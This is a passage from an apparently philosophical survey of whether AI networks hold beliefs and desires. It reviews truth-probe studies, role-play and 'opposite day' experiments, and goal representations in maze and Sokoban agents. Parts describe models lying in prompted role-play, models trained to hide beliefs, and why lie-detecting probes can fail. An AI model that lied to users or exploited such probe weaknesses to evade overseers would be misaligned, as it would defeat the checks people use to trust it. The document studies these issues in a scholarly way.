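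A network of this size has 68 weights and 5 biases, which are constants added at the hidden and output units. Many of these numbers affect the answer to any one sentence, and each affects the answers to many sentences. No part of the network stores only the information that dogs have fur.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sentences as Network A, plus "Fish have eggs". In older models of memory, which gave each proposition its own node, a programmer could add this sentence without changing anything else. Network B differed from Network A in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new sentence. Both networks had stored the information that dogs have fur, but they shared no internal feature that would justify grouping them together as believers of that proposition.

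Some critics replied that the belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden units. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", for example, the four hidden units have the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. But the network has this pattern only while it processes that sentence, whereas people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials and rarely think about it. Other critics identified the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that the same weights underlie all these dispositions, so it makes no sense to say that one was active and another was not.

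This argument applies less well to what a language model is using at a given moment. The four hidden units of Network A have only one activation pattern at a time, but one activation vector in a language model can contain many features at once. If a model playing Clouseau had one feature for the closed hotel and another for the cancelled train, a researcher could suppress each in turn and see whether the model still concluded that the butler was lying.

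Removing a desire to test whether it caused an action can mislead. In another of their examples, Alice goes to her office to talk to her research assistant. She also wants to send some e-mail, and would have gone for that reason if she had not wanted to talk to him. Someone who removed her desire to talk to him would find that she still went, and might wrongly conclude that this desire had played no part.

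The argument also doesn't apply well to information in a prompt. If a user writes that the keys are in the refrigerator, the model can use this without retraining, and the user can remove it by deleting the sentence. The information in the weights, however, may be impossible to separate into beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden method of storing each proposition separately would seriously undermine their argument. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but it can still delete that sentence alone. The experiment that edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome tried to change one stored fact in this way. It only partly worked, and Chalmers adds that such representations seem tied to words, since the model treats "cheese" and "fromage" separately. The edited representation looks more like an association between words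 than a belief.

A separate objection is that common-sense psychology may not depend on how a system's internal parts are arranged. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that quantum physics does not vindicate our ordinary picture of tables and chairs either, and this doesn't imply that there are none. Dispositionalists can accept this reply because they never required a separate state for each belief. But they still have to explain what makes it true that Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel and not his belief about the train. A similar question matters in practice when a model turns down a loan, since the applicant may want to know whether the reason was her income or her neighbourhood.

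### States that describe and direct at once

A network might have single states that each function as both a belief and a desire. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that animals have many such states.

Millikan's simplest example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call directs the chicks, because its function is to bring them to the food. It also describes the situation, because it can do them good only if food is there. Millikan translates the directive part as "come here now and eat!" and the descriptive part as "here's food now". A chick with separate beliefs and desires would have to form a belief that there is food, combine it with a desire to eat, and work out what to do. She assumes that the call leads the chick to act without these steps.

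For this reason, she thinks such states are more primitive than beliefs and desires, not just pairs of them. An animal can use a belief only by combining it with a goal, and it needs some information about how to reach a goal before the goal is of any use. It therefore needs at least a simple capacity for practical reasoning to use either.

Millikan suspects that human intentions are also of this kind. Someone who intends to lock up at six uses the intention to guide her actions and also treats it as a fact about the future when she plans the rest of her evening. Storing the same thing twice would be wasteful for a brain. What the intention directs and what it describes are the same, whereas in the hen's call they differ.

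The account conflicts with Fodor's, in which content and attitude vary independently. Millikan derives content from function. A thing's function is roughly what past examples of it did that explains why more of them still exist. A representation directs if its function is to guide its users to bring about what it represents. It describes if its users can perform their own functions in the normal way only when it is true. On this view, there is no content without an attitude, and the hen's call has a different content under each attitude. A researcher who found that a probe responded to "food" in a chick's brain could not treat "food" as a complete content and add the attitude later.

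Suppose a language model has an internal state that becomes active when a user asks for something dangerous, and that makes the model refuse. Evidence that the request is harmless weakens the state, as it would weaken a belief. Strengthening the state makes the model refuse harmless requests, as a stronger desire to refuse would. If a test could return only "belief" or "desire", the answer would depend on which experiment the researcher chose.

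It would be more informative to report both contents, "this is dangerous" and "refuse", and to say whether the model can use one without the other. To test this, the researcher could ask the model to sort requests into dangerous and harmless ones, with nothing to refuse. If the state helped the model sort them, it would be close to an ordinary belief that usually leads to refusal. If the state could only produce refusals, it would be closer to the hen's call.

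The same question arises about bees. A bee's dance tells other bees where nectar is and where to fly. But Millikan notes that bees ignore a dance that places the nectar where they have previously found a large body of water. This suggests they can check the description against what they already know before acting on it.

In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that the category may be too broad. He argues that, combined with the main principles of theories like Millikan's, it implies that every representation must both describe and direct. The label would then not distinguish the hen's call from an ordinary belief. The sorting test avoids this problem because it depends on what the system can do with each part, not on a particular theory of meaning.

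It may also be too easy to call a state directive. Ward (2026) argues that directive representations help explain how a system reaches an outcome when conditions vary, so a state must contribute to the outcome without depending on any one behaviour. The refusal state would fail this requirement if it only triggered a stock apology. It would come closer to meeting it if it led the model to give a vague answer or change the subject when researchers prevented the model from refusing openly. Ward accepts that far fewer states will count as directive on this account.

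### Preferences written as expectations

Active inference, a theory of the brain and behaviour associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats preferences as a kind of expectation. An agent that prefers to be warm expects to be warm, and acts to make this come true. In a common version, the agent chooses the policy π, or course of action, with the lowest expected free energy:

G(π) = −Σ Q(o | π) ln P(o | C) − expected information gain

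The sum is over possible outcomes o, such as a door being locked or unlocked. Q(o | π) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome o if it follows policy π. P(o | C) is its prior expectation of that outcome, where C stands for its preferences, and ln P(o | C) serves as a utility.

Suppose a robot guard has a prior expectation of 0.9 that a door is locked. It predicts that the door will be locked with probability 0.95 if it patrols and 0.5 if it stays put. If neither policy would give it any information, the expected free energy G is about 0.22 for patrolling and 1.20 for staying, so it patrols because that policy has the lower G.

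The guard now has two kinds of probability for the same content. If it learned that patrols often fail, its prediction of 0.95 should drop, but its prior expectation of 0.9 would stay the same and keep causing the guard to lock doors. The 0.9 therefore functions as a desire. But it obeys the axioms of probability, so it would pass Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence test. Checking whether "A and B" ever scores higher than A can identify ordinary utilities, but it would not identify this desire either. A researcher would have to change the evidence and see which number changed.

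The theory's account of movement comes closer to a single state that works as both a belief and a desire. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm and temporarily gives less weight to sensations that the arm is down. The muscles then move until the prediction is true. Meanwhile, the prediction resists contrary evidence, as a desire would, but the brain can also rely on it to make further predictions, as Millikan thinks people rely on their intentions.

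Language models have a similar ambiguity, whether or not they work by active inference. After reinforcement learning, their next-word probabilities reflect both what usually follows in text and what training rewarded.

### Whether the experiments have found the right states

Representationalist folk mentalism is the view that having a belief or desire means having an internal representation with the right content, and that language models have such states, or at least robust precursors of them. Critics argue that neither probes nor interventions have found representations of the required sort in leading models. They conclude that it is too early to accept the view, not that it is false. They hope their criticisms will guide further research.

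The case for this view is easiest to make against evidence from probes, which cannot show that a model uses the information they detect. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe an intervention that tested this. When researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, as in choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", where the nearer noun is singular. This is strong evidence that the model used the information, but the information is about grammar, and someone can know that "keys" is plural without believing anything about any keys.

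Other interventions come closer to beliefs about the world, but researchers trained the Othello network only on that game. The content of the Golden Gate feature is also in some doubt because, as Chalmers notes, other bridges can activate it.

Anthropic's 2026 experiments on representations of being in an evaluation answer part of the criticism, because they changed a leading model's behaviour, but they did not distinguish belief from acceptance.

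Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world. Their argument is compatible with the criticism if a system can represent the world without having beliefs about it, as a map represents a city without believing that the station is north of the river.

A worse argument for scepticism is that language models cannot have beliefs because they only predict the next word. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. Language models are trained further after next-word prediction, and the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does.

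### Asking less of belief

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend attributing beliefs to language models against the charge that their abilities are too fragile. They compare a fragile model to a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor would reasonably suspect that she had memorised the answers. But failures can have causes other than memorisation. Some language models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few longer pieces and had no direct access to its letters. People make systematic mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many give a number without noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

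A model's failure in one task doesn't show that it lacks a belief. Whether the failure counts against the belief depends on how good the alternative explanation is. In the Eiffel Tower case, for example, the edit may have been incomplete, and the model's original belief may have been more robust than the one the researchers tried to give it.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a modest form of a view they call inflationism, which holds that when a system behaves as if it has a mind, we have some reason to attribute mental states to it unless we find a special reason not to. They apply this to states that make few metaphysical demands, such as beliefs and desires, and advise more caution about consciousness. They compare the case to that of a pen pal whom we have never met but would naturally take to have a mind.

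This proposal is a reasonable place to start, but it does not settle which attitude a system has. If a pen pal wrote every letter in character, we would be right to think they had a mind but wrong about most of what they believed. The proposal also assumes that a system has to meet few conditions to have beliefs, which Ramsey and colleagues deny.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) defends that assumption by distinguishing "deep" concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, from "shallow" ones, which largely do not. It classes belief and desire as shallow. If this is right, storing everything in the same weights does not prevent a system from having beliefs. The best evidence against this view comes from cases like Clouseau's, because we do seem to care which of his beliefs produced the conclusion.

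Chalmers avoids some of these disputes with his generalized attitudes, which require neither a mind nor a human architecture. Researchers who doubt that an AI system has beliefs and desires can still investigate its models, goals and probabilities. The contents of these attitudes need not resemble sentences. A mouse, for example, may have something like a map of its surroundings, which can be accurate or inaccurate. Chalmers also expects researchers to develop new categories of attitude as they learn more, which would leave room for states that both describe the world and direct action. He grants that an explanation in terms of algorithms will often predict a system's behaviour better, but thinks that only attitudes can explain, in terms people can follow, why it acted.

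Distributed storage remains a problem even if we drop the requirement that a system have a mind. Chalmers says that systems can have attitudes without being built around them, and a thought log for Network A could list the sentences it classed as true. But he also proposes reason logging, which would record the links between attitudes. If Ramsey and colleagues are right about Network A, there would be no such links to record, however much anyone knew about the weights.

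*Three frameworks for AI mentality* also proposes that belief comes in degrees along several dimensions, so a language model could have states that are more like beliefs than a thermostat's and less like them than a person's. How belief-like a state is differs from the system's credence, or degree of confidence, so a system might be certain of something in a state that was only slightly belief-like.

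The separate dimensions matter because a single score could rate two different states as equally belief-like. The refusal state might respond to evidence as well as any belief does but be useful only for refusing. Another state might serve every goal the model had but never change in response to evidence. A researcher could correct the model's mistakes with new evidence in the first case, but would have to retrain the model in the second.

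## Do truth probes find belief?

Researchers who try to read a language model's beliefs from its activations usually look for a truth direction, which separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Such a direction might mark what the model believes, what is true within a supposition or a story, or only what the current speaker would say. All three possibilities predict the same result for ordinary facts such as "Paris is in France", so the most useful experiments test cases where their predictions differ.

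### An early classifier

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false sentences by swapping in a value from elsewhere in a table, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They ran each sentence through a language model and trained a small network to predict from the model's activations whether the sentence was true. They always trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning what true sentences about the test topic looked like.

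The classifier, using the best layer, was right on average 71% of the time for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. Both models are small and old by present standards. When Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and had it label the next sentence itself, it was right only 54% of the time. So its activations contained information about truth that its answers hardly reflected. The examples may not have made the task clear enough for the model to perform it, or the model may never have used the information in answering, which would count against calling the information a belief.

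Azaria and Mitchell expected a model to represent whether a statement is true because this helps it predict what comes next. A text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to call this an old misconception, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets. But this is an equally good reason to expect a model to represent what is true in a story. A novel set in a world where the sun does orbit the Earth will not go on to correct the first statement.

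Azaria and Mitchell also tried the classifier on 14 extra sentences. It gave "Harry Potter is real" a score of 0.002 and "Harry Potter is fictional" 0.93, so it did not score him as real just because he is real in the novels. Its scores also did not simply measure how probable the text was. The model assigned a higher probability to "The Earth is flat" than to "The world is round and rotates", but the classifier scored them 0.03 and 0.62. The classifier gave a score near 1 to Jennifer Aniston being an actress, but only 0.64 to her being "a female person", which is equally true but rarely written. A few sentences prove little, but we would expect this last difference if the classifier were partly responding to what people tend to assert.

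### The word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann, who later proposed the four criteria for belief-like representations, rebuilt this classifier for a larger model, LLaMA 30b. It was right about 82% of the time on scientific facts. They then tested it on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and its accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, depending on the layer. A classifier that always ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so this one seems to have ignored it some of the time. Even after they added the original facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training set, it scored only 53% to 60%.

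Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had probably found something that only correlated with truth in the training sentences. They list many candidates, including "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by person X". More training data would rule out some of these, but researchers can only use sentences they can label with confidence, and most of those are also commonly believed and found in textbooks.

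In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked more carefully for representations of truth in Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. They used simple statements in fixed forms, and included negations partly to separate truth from probable text. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability the 70-billion-parameter model gave the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. A direction that separates true from false statements in both sets must therefore track something other than how probable the text is.

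The larger models seemed to have more general truth directions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated along one direction when they had the form "x is larger than y" and along the opposite direction when they had the form "x is smaller than y". In the largest model, both sets separated along the same direction.

Marks and Tegmark also showed that the models use these states. They gave a model two labelled statements, then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and replaced some of its activations with ones from the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Activations at the end of the statement strongly affected whether the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE". In further interventions, they made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Changing the representation therefore changed what the models did, which Azaria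 and Mitchell had not shown. In the patching experiment, however, the model only labelled statements. Someone labelling statements by whether they were true in a novel would also need to represent which ones were true there, and would also change her labels if that representation changed.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why a probe trained only on sentences without "not" fails on sentences with it. Marks and Tegmark had found that such probes fail, and that adding negated sentences on one topic lets a probe succeed on others. Bürger and colleagues approximate the activations for a statement as:

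activations ≈ topic average + τt_G + τpt_P

Here τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P points from false to true for ordinary statements and from true to false for negated ones.

The average true statement therefore differs from the average false one by 2(t_G + t_P) among ordinary statements, and by 2(t_G − t_P) among negated ones. A probe trained only on ordinary statements will learn roughly the direction t_G + t_P. On negated statements, its average score for true ones will exceed its average score for false ones by:

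2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If the two vectors are equally long, this is zero and the probe cannot separate the statements. If t_P is longer, the probe will tend to rank false statements above true ones, which could be why Levinstein and Herrmann's classifier did worse than chance.

When Bürger and colleagues trained on both kinds of statement, they could isolate t_G. In Llama 3 8B, a probe based on t_G was right 94% of the time about topics they had left out of training. They found the same two directions in models from several families, though they allow that other types of statement might reveal more. They did not test whether intervening on these directions changes a model's answers.

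### Rewording

Under the coherence criterion, a belief probe should give the same reading when a sentence is reworded. Bürger and colleagues trained their probe on English sentences, and it did only a few percentage points worse on German translations. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was less robust. It gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a score of 0.99, but the score fell to 0.71 when they misspelled his surname and to 0.05 when they called him a "basketeer".

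*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests truth probes, including Azaria and Mitchell's, on transformed versions of statements. It uses perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, to gauge how far each version departs from familiar text. It concludes, in the words of its subtitle, that "truthfulness representations rely on superficial resemblance".

When a probe fails on a reworded statement, the problem could be in the probe or the model, and the model's own answers can help show which. If the model still answers correctly, it has kept the information in a form the probe missed. If its answers also get worse, it may only ever have had an association between particular words, as seemed to be true of the edited fact about the Eiffel Tower.

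### What consistency cannot select

In 2022, before any of these studies, Burns, Ye and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had proposed a way to find truth without labels. This would be useful for questions that people cannot answer themselves. They took yes–no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" (x+) and once by "No" (x−). They subtracted the average activations of each group to remove the difference between the two words. Then they trained a linear probe to give each version a score p between 0 and 1, by minimising:

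(p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term requires the two scores to add up to 1, because exactly one of the answers is true. The second requires one of the scores to be close to 0. Without it, the probe could give every answer a score of 0.5.

The probe was right 71% of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67% for the models' own answers and 84% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80% to 71%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. We would expect the probe to stay accurate if it had found a belief and the model was merely imitating the wrong answers. But many of the questions were about a text in the prompt, such as whether a film review was favourable,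 and a representation of the review's tone could be just as steady.

The formula itself does not favor probes that respond to belief. Suppose x+ is the statement that a door is locked and x− is the statement that it is not. The table shows the loss for probes that respond to different things.

| What the probe responds to | p(x+) | p(x−) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model believes that the door is locked | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
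| The door is locked in the story | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| The model wants the door to be locked | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| The sentence does not contain "not" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| The model disbelieves that the door is locked, and scores mark disbelief | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| The model has a credence of 0.6 that the door is locked | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| The model does not care whether the door is locked, and scores mark desire | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8125 |

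In the first five rows the scores add up to 1, so the first term is 0 and the loss is 0.05². A probe for desire would do badly only on questions where the model was indifferent. If a probe measured credence, it would do badly whenever the model was unsure, and could reduce its loss by giving more extreme scores. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probe's scores therefore cannot be the model's credences. The fifth row shows that the loss cannot even distinguish truth from falsity. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling of the probe's two answers was more accurate.

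Levinstein and Herrmann observed the failure described in the fourth row. They trained probes by this method on simple facts and their negations. The losses were very low, but the probes were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. The probes had mainly learned to detect "not", although subtracting the averages should have prevented this.

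Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for any division of the questions into two groups, h = 1 and h = 0, a probe with p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h has a loss of exactly 0, whatever the division means. A linear probe may not be able to express every such division, so the proof does not show what training will find in practice, and they ran experiments to test this.

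First they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. Many of the probes then identified the added word perfectly but did no better than chance on the review. In a more realistic version, they described a character, Alice, as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and added that she thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but did badly on the reviews.

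The probe seems to have found a character's belief instead of the model's, but Farquhar and colleagues mention a simpler explanation. The probe might only detect whether the last word of the prompt, "positive" or "negative", matches the word in the sentence about Alice. Or the model may have trusted Alice, since the prompt recommended her so strongly.

Neither explanation works so well for their next experiment, in which the model had to choose the topic of a text. The prompt included examples in which Alice chose correctly unless the topic was a company, when she always gave a wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. It ended with a new text but not her answer. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes trained by Burns and colleagues' method gave the answer Alice would have given. The rest mostly gave the right answer, although the probes' training differed only in the random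 starting point. Two other methods that used no labels also mostly gave the right answer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the probes' answers with the correct answers and with Alice's, but not with the model's own answers, so these experiments do not show whether the model's behaviour also followed Alice. A probe trained with labels did well in all of them, so the correct answer was still in the activations, but something else was more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency requirements will not solve the problem, because a capable model will also represent other people's beliefs, and many of those are consistent too.

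### Truth that changes during a conversation

Labels can make a probe ignore Alice, but what the probe measures may still change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on Google's Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They asked the model yes–no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", supplied each answer in turn, and trained a probe to recognise the factually correct one from the model's activations.

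They then told the model that it was opposite day and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. After two examples, the probe began scoring false answers above true ones, and the model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%. Someone who plays this game still believes that sound cannot travel through a vacuum, so the probe had apparently detected which answer was appropriate rather than what the model believed.

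To correct this, Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probe with examples from opposite day, labelled by what is actually true. To succeed, the new probe had to find something that stayed the same when the model was playing the game. They used it to follow two long conversations. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The researchers inserted Gemma's side of both conversations as though Gemma had written it, then asked their questions at different points.

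The probe's readings for general facts stayed roughly the same, and the model still answered 95% of those questions correctly. For questions about the topic of the conversation, the readings reversed and the model's answers moved in the same direction. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 36% on questions about consciousness and from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar reversal in the readings when Gemma wrote its own replies in the conversation about consciousness.

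The conversations changed both the model's internal state and its answers, but Lampinen and colleagues think that the model was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge had not changed. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth according to which side the model was speaking for, whereas a person who argued both sides of a debate in turn would not change her mind with every reply.

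They also added one exchange to the end of the conversation about chakras. The user said the model had been under evaluation and asked it to review its replies, and the model criticised them. This moved the readings a good way back towards the facts, but not all the way. The exchange is like calling off a game, which should end a pretence but not a belief. However, the researchers scripted the criticism, so the model may only have switched from playing a god to playing a critic.

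If the model was pretending, Nichols and Stich's theory predicts that it also kept an accurate representation of the facts about chakras. The experiment found no sign of one. The reversal appeared at all the later layers where the probe could read truth reliably. An accurate representation might still exist along another direction, but the researchers had already chosen the probe's direction to be as robust as they could make it.

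Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model just before it answered, along a related direction that normally made it say "Yes". This made it more likely to say "No" after the conversation about chakras, but still had its usual effect after the one about consciousness. So researchers cannot assume that an intervention tested on short prompts will work later in a conversation. This may matter more for larger models, since the reversals were weaker in a version of Gemma with 12 billion parameters and the researchers found little change in one with 4 billion.

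### Stories and invented houses

Lampinen and colleagues found much smaller changes after fiction. In one test, the prompt contained a user's request for a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, followed by a pre-written story as the model's reply. When the researchers then asked questions, the probe's readings hardly changed. They changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model with the same name as the one being tested became conscious. The paper gives the accuracy of the model's answers after the conversations but not after the stories, so it is unclear whether its behaviour was equally stable.

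This resembles the quarantining of pretence in children's play. But a user asked the questions after the story ended, and a person who has just read a novel also takes such questions to be about the real world. The result doesn't show what the probe would have read while the model was partway through the story.

Bürger and colleagues tested their probe on statements made within an imaginary situation. They gave Llama 3 8B 26 role-play scenarios, each in one version with a reason to lie and another without. In one, the model plays an estate agent who badly needs to sell a house with hidden termites. When a buyer asks about pests, the model answers that it knows of no problem. The researchers sorted the replies by hand and kept 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers. Their probe, trained only on simple facts, classified 94% of these correctly.

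Here the probe marked the model's statement that there were no pests as false. The house and its termites existed only in the prompt, so the probe may have detected a conflict with something the model was supposing rather than with something it believed. It might also have detected some other sign of lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) finds that activation probes do much worse on models trained to have hidden beliefs than on models prompted to lie, and concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

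### Which readings remain

Marks and Tegmark's negated sentences show that not every truth probe just measures how probable a text is. A probe might instead measure how likely the current speaker is to assert something, which is harder to rule out. This would explain why the first probe reversed on opposite day, and most of what happened in the two long conversations. It does not explain the result for the estate agent, who asserted what the probe marked as false.

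Belief explains why the readings for general facts were so stable and why interventions affected the models' answers. It is a less plausible explanation in the case of the argument between the two copies. Interpretationists might reply that each side was a separate agent with its own beliefs, but each agent would then have to disappear whenever the other spoke.

Another interpretation is that the probe tracks what the character believes. This fits both the estate agent and the model that described itself as a god. The estate agent knows about the termites, so he believes that what he says is false, while the character who claims to be a god apparently believes it. Farquhar and colleagues' results with Alice also support this interpretation. But these experiments used different models and probes, and they may not all have found the same thing.

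One experiment could separate these readings. A user tells a model that her office door is unlocked, then asks for a story in which that door is locked. Three guards in the story describe the door. The first knows it is locked and says so. The second also knows, but lies and says it is unlocked. The third wrongly thinks it is unlocked, and says it is locked because he wants to deceive someone. The table shows how the probe should classify each guard's statement.

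| What the probe responds to | First guard: "It is locked" | Second guard: "It is unlocked" | Third guard: "It is locked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model believes about the real door | False | True | False |
| What the model supposes, or what is true in the story | True | False | True |
| What the speaker believes | True | False | False |
| What the speaker is likely to assert | True | True | True |

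A researcher who found the second pattern would still not know whether the model was supposing that the door was locked or believed that it was locked in the story. To test this, she could change the subject and later ask about the plot. The model should still be able to draw on a belief about the story then, whereas the supposition should have ended with the story.

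## Do networks have states that work as desires?

Researchers have no labelled examples of a network's goals, so they need another way to identify them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that there is no established method for attributing goals to such systems. They propose combining behavioural tests with an examination of internal representations, and they try this on a language model that has to reach a goal in a two-dimensional grid. In a setting like this, the researcher knows the goal and can compare the agent's behaviour with the best possible behaviour.

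Researchers have changed the activations of smaller networks in similar settings to see where the agents would go. Changing a state that sets an aim should change what the network works towards but not its information about the world, and the state should last while the aim is unmet.

### Moving the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner instead.

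Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Three distances, including the number of steps to the cheese, predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, whereas always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close. Mini and colleagues conclude that it pursues different goals in different contexts. But it might instead desire only cheese and have a poor belief about where to find it, such as that cheese is in the corner unless there is some nearby.

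About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, which correspond roughly to the layout of the maze. In eleven of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. The team replaced the activations in these eleven channels with ones from another maze. The network's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So these channels affect the network's moves mainly, though not only, through the position of the cheese.

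The team could also redirect the network by changing one activation out of 32,768. They raised a single value in one channel, and the network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they calculated a score for the direct path to each square:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the network gives to the n correct moves. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with no cheese, the average score was 0.647 when the team edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. On a path of ten moves, those scores would mean a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of reaching the target square without a wrong move. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. It was hardest to send the network to squares far from the route to the corner.

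Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. "Goal" can mean the place an agent is heading for or its aim of getting there, and the channels seem to represent only the place. They change when somebody moves the cheese, as a belief about its position should, whereas a desire for cheese would stay the same. If the channels do represent only the place, the edit changed where the network took the cheese to be without changing its aim, just as lying to a thirsty man about where the tap is can redirect him without changing his desire for water.

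Another of their interventions supports this interpretation. The team subtracted the network's activations on a maze without cheese from its activations on the same maze with cheese. When they then subtracted this "cheese vector" while the network was choosing its moves, it became much less likely to go for the cheese. In most of the examples they examined, the network behaved just as it did when they hid the cheese, which suggests that the subtraction removed information about the cheese rather than weakening a desire for it. Subtracting the vector also worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas weakening a desire for cheese should make a difference wherever the cheese is. If the vector encoded a desire, adding it should make the network more likely to seek cheese, but it did not. That is less surprising if the vector carries the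 information that there is cheese in a certain place, which the network already had.

A second vector looks more like a desire, but it may instead represent a belief. The network usually stopped short of the extreme top-right corner. The team altered a maze so that a path led all the way there, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding the resulting vector made the network more likely to go to the corner. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network keeps track of how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. But since the vector comes from a change to the maze, it may represent that a path to the corner exists. That could change where the network goes without changing what it wants, just as someone who already wants to get to the roof will take the stairs once she learns that they go all the way up. If Mini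 and colleagues are right, subtracting the vector should have lowered the priority, but it did not make the network less likely to go to the corner.

The channels could also be states that both describe and direct, like the hen's call. This network uses the position of the cheese for only one purpose, so nobody can check whether the information is available for other purposes. A researcher could train a new network to fetch the cheese when a light is green and avoid it when the light is red, and then edit the channels to mark an empty square. The network should go to that square on green and avoid it on red if the channels hold a belief about the cheese, but go there on both if they amount to an instruction to go there.

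### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid until each is on a target. A box pushed into the wrong corner may be stuck permanently, so planning helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays the game well, although its designers gave it no component for predicting the consequences of its moves.

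The researchers trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square, and from which side. They also trained probes to predict whether it would push a box off the square, and in which direction. The labels came from what the agent went on to do. The probes did far better than similar ones that received only the layout of the board, and their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In some games, the agent first represented a short route, then replaced it with a longer one when the short one would not work. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves before starting, its represented routes became more accurate.

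To check whether the agent uses these representations, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long solution, where the agent would normally choose the short one. They added the direction the probe had learned for "never" at squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added directions of similar size from untrained probes.

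| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

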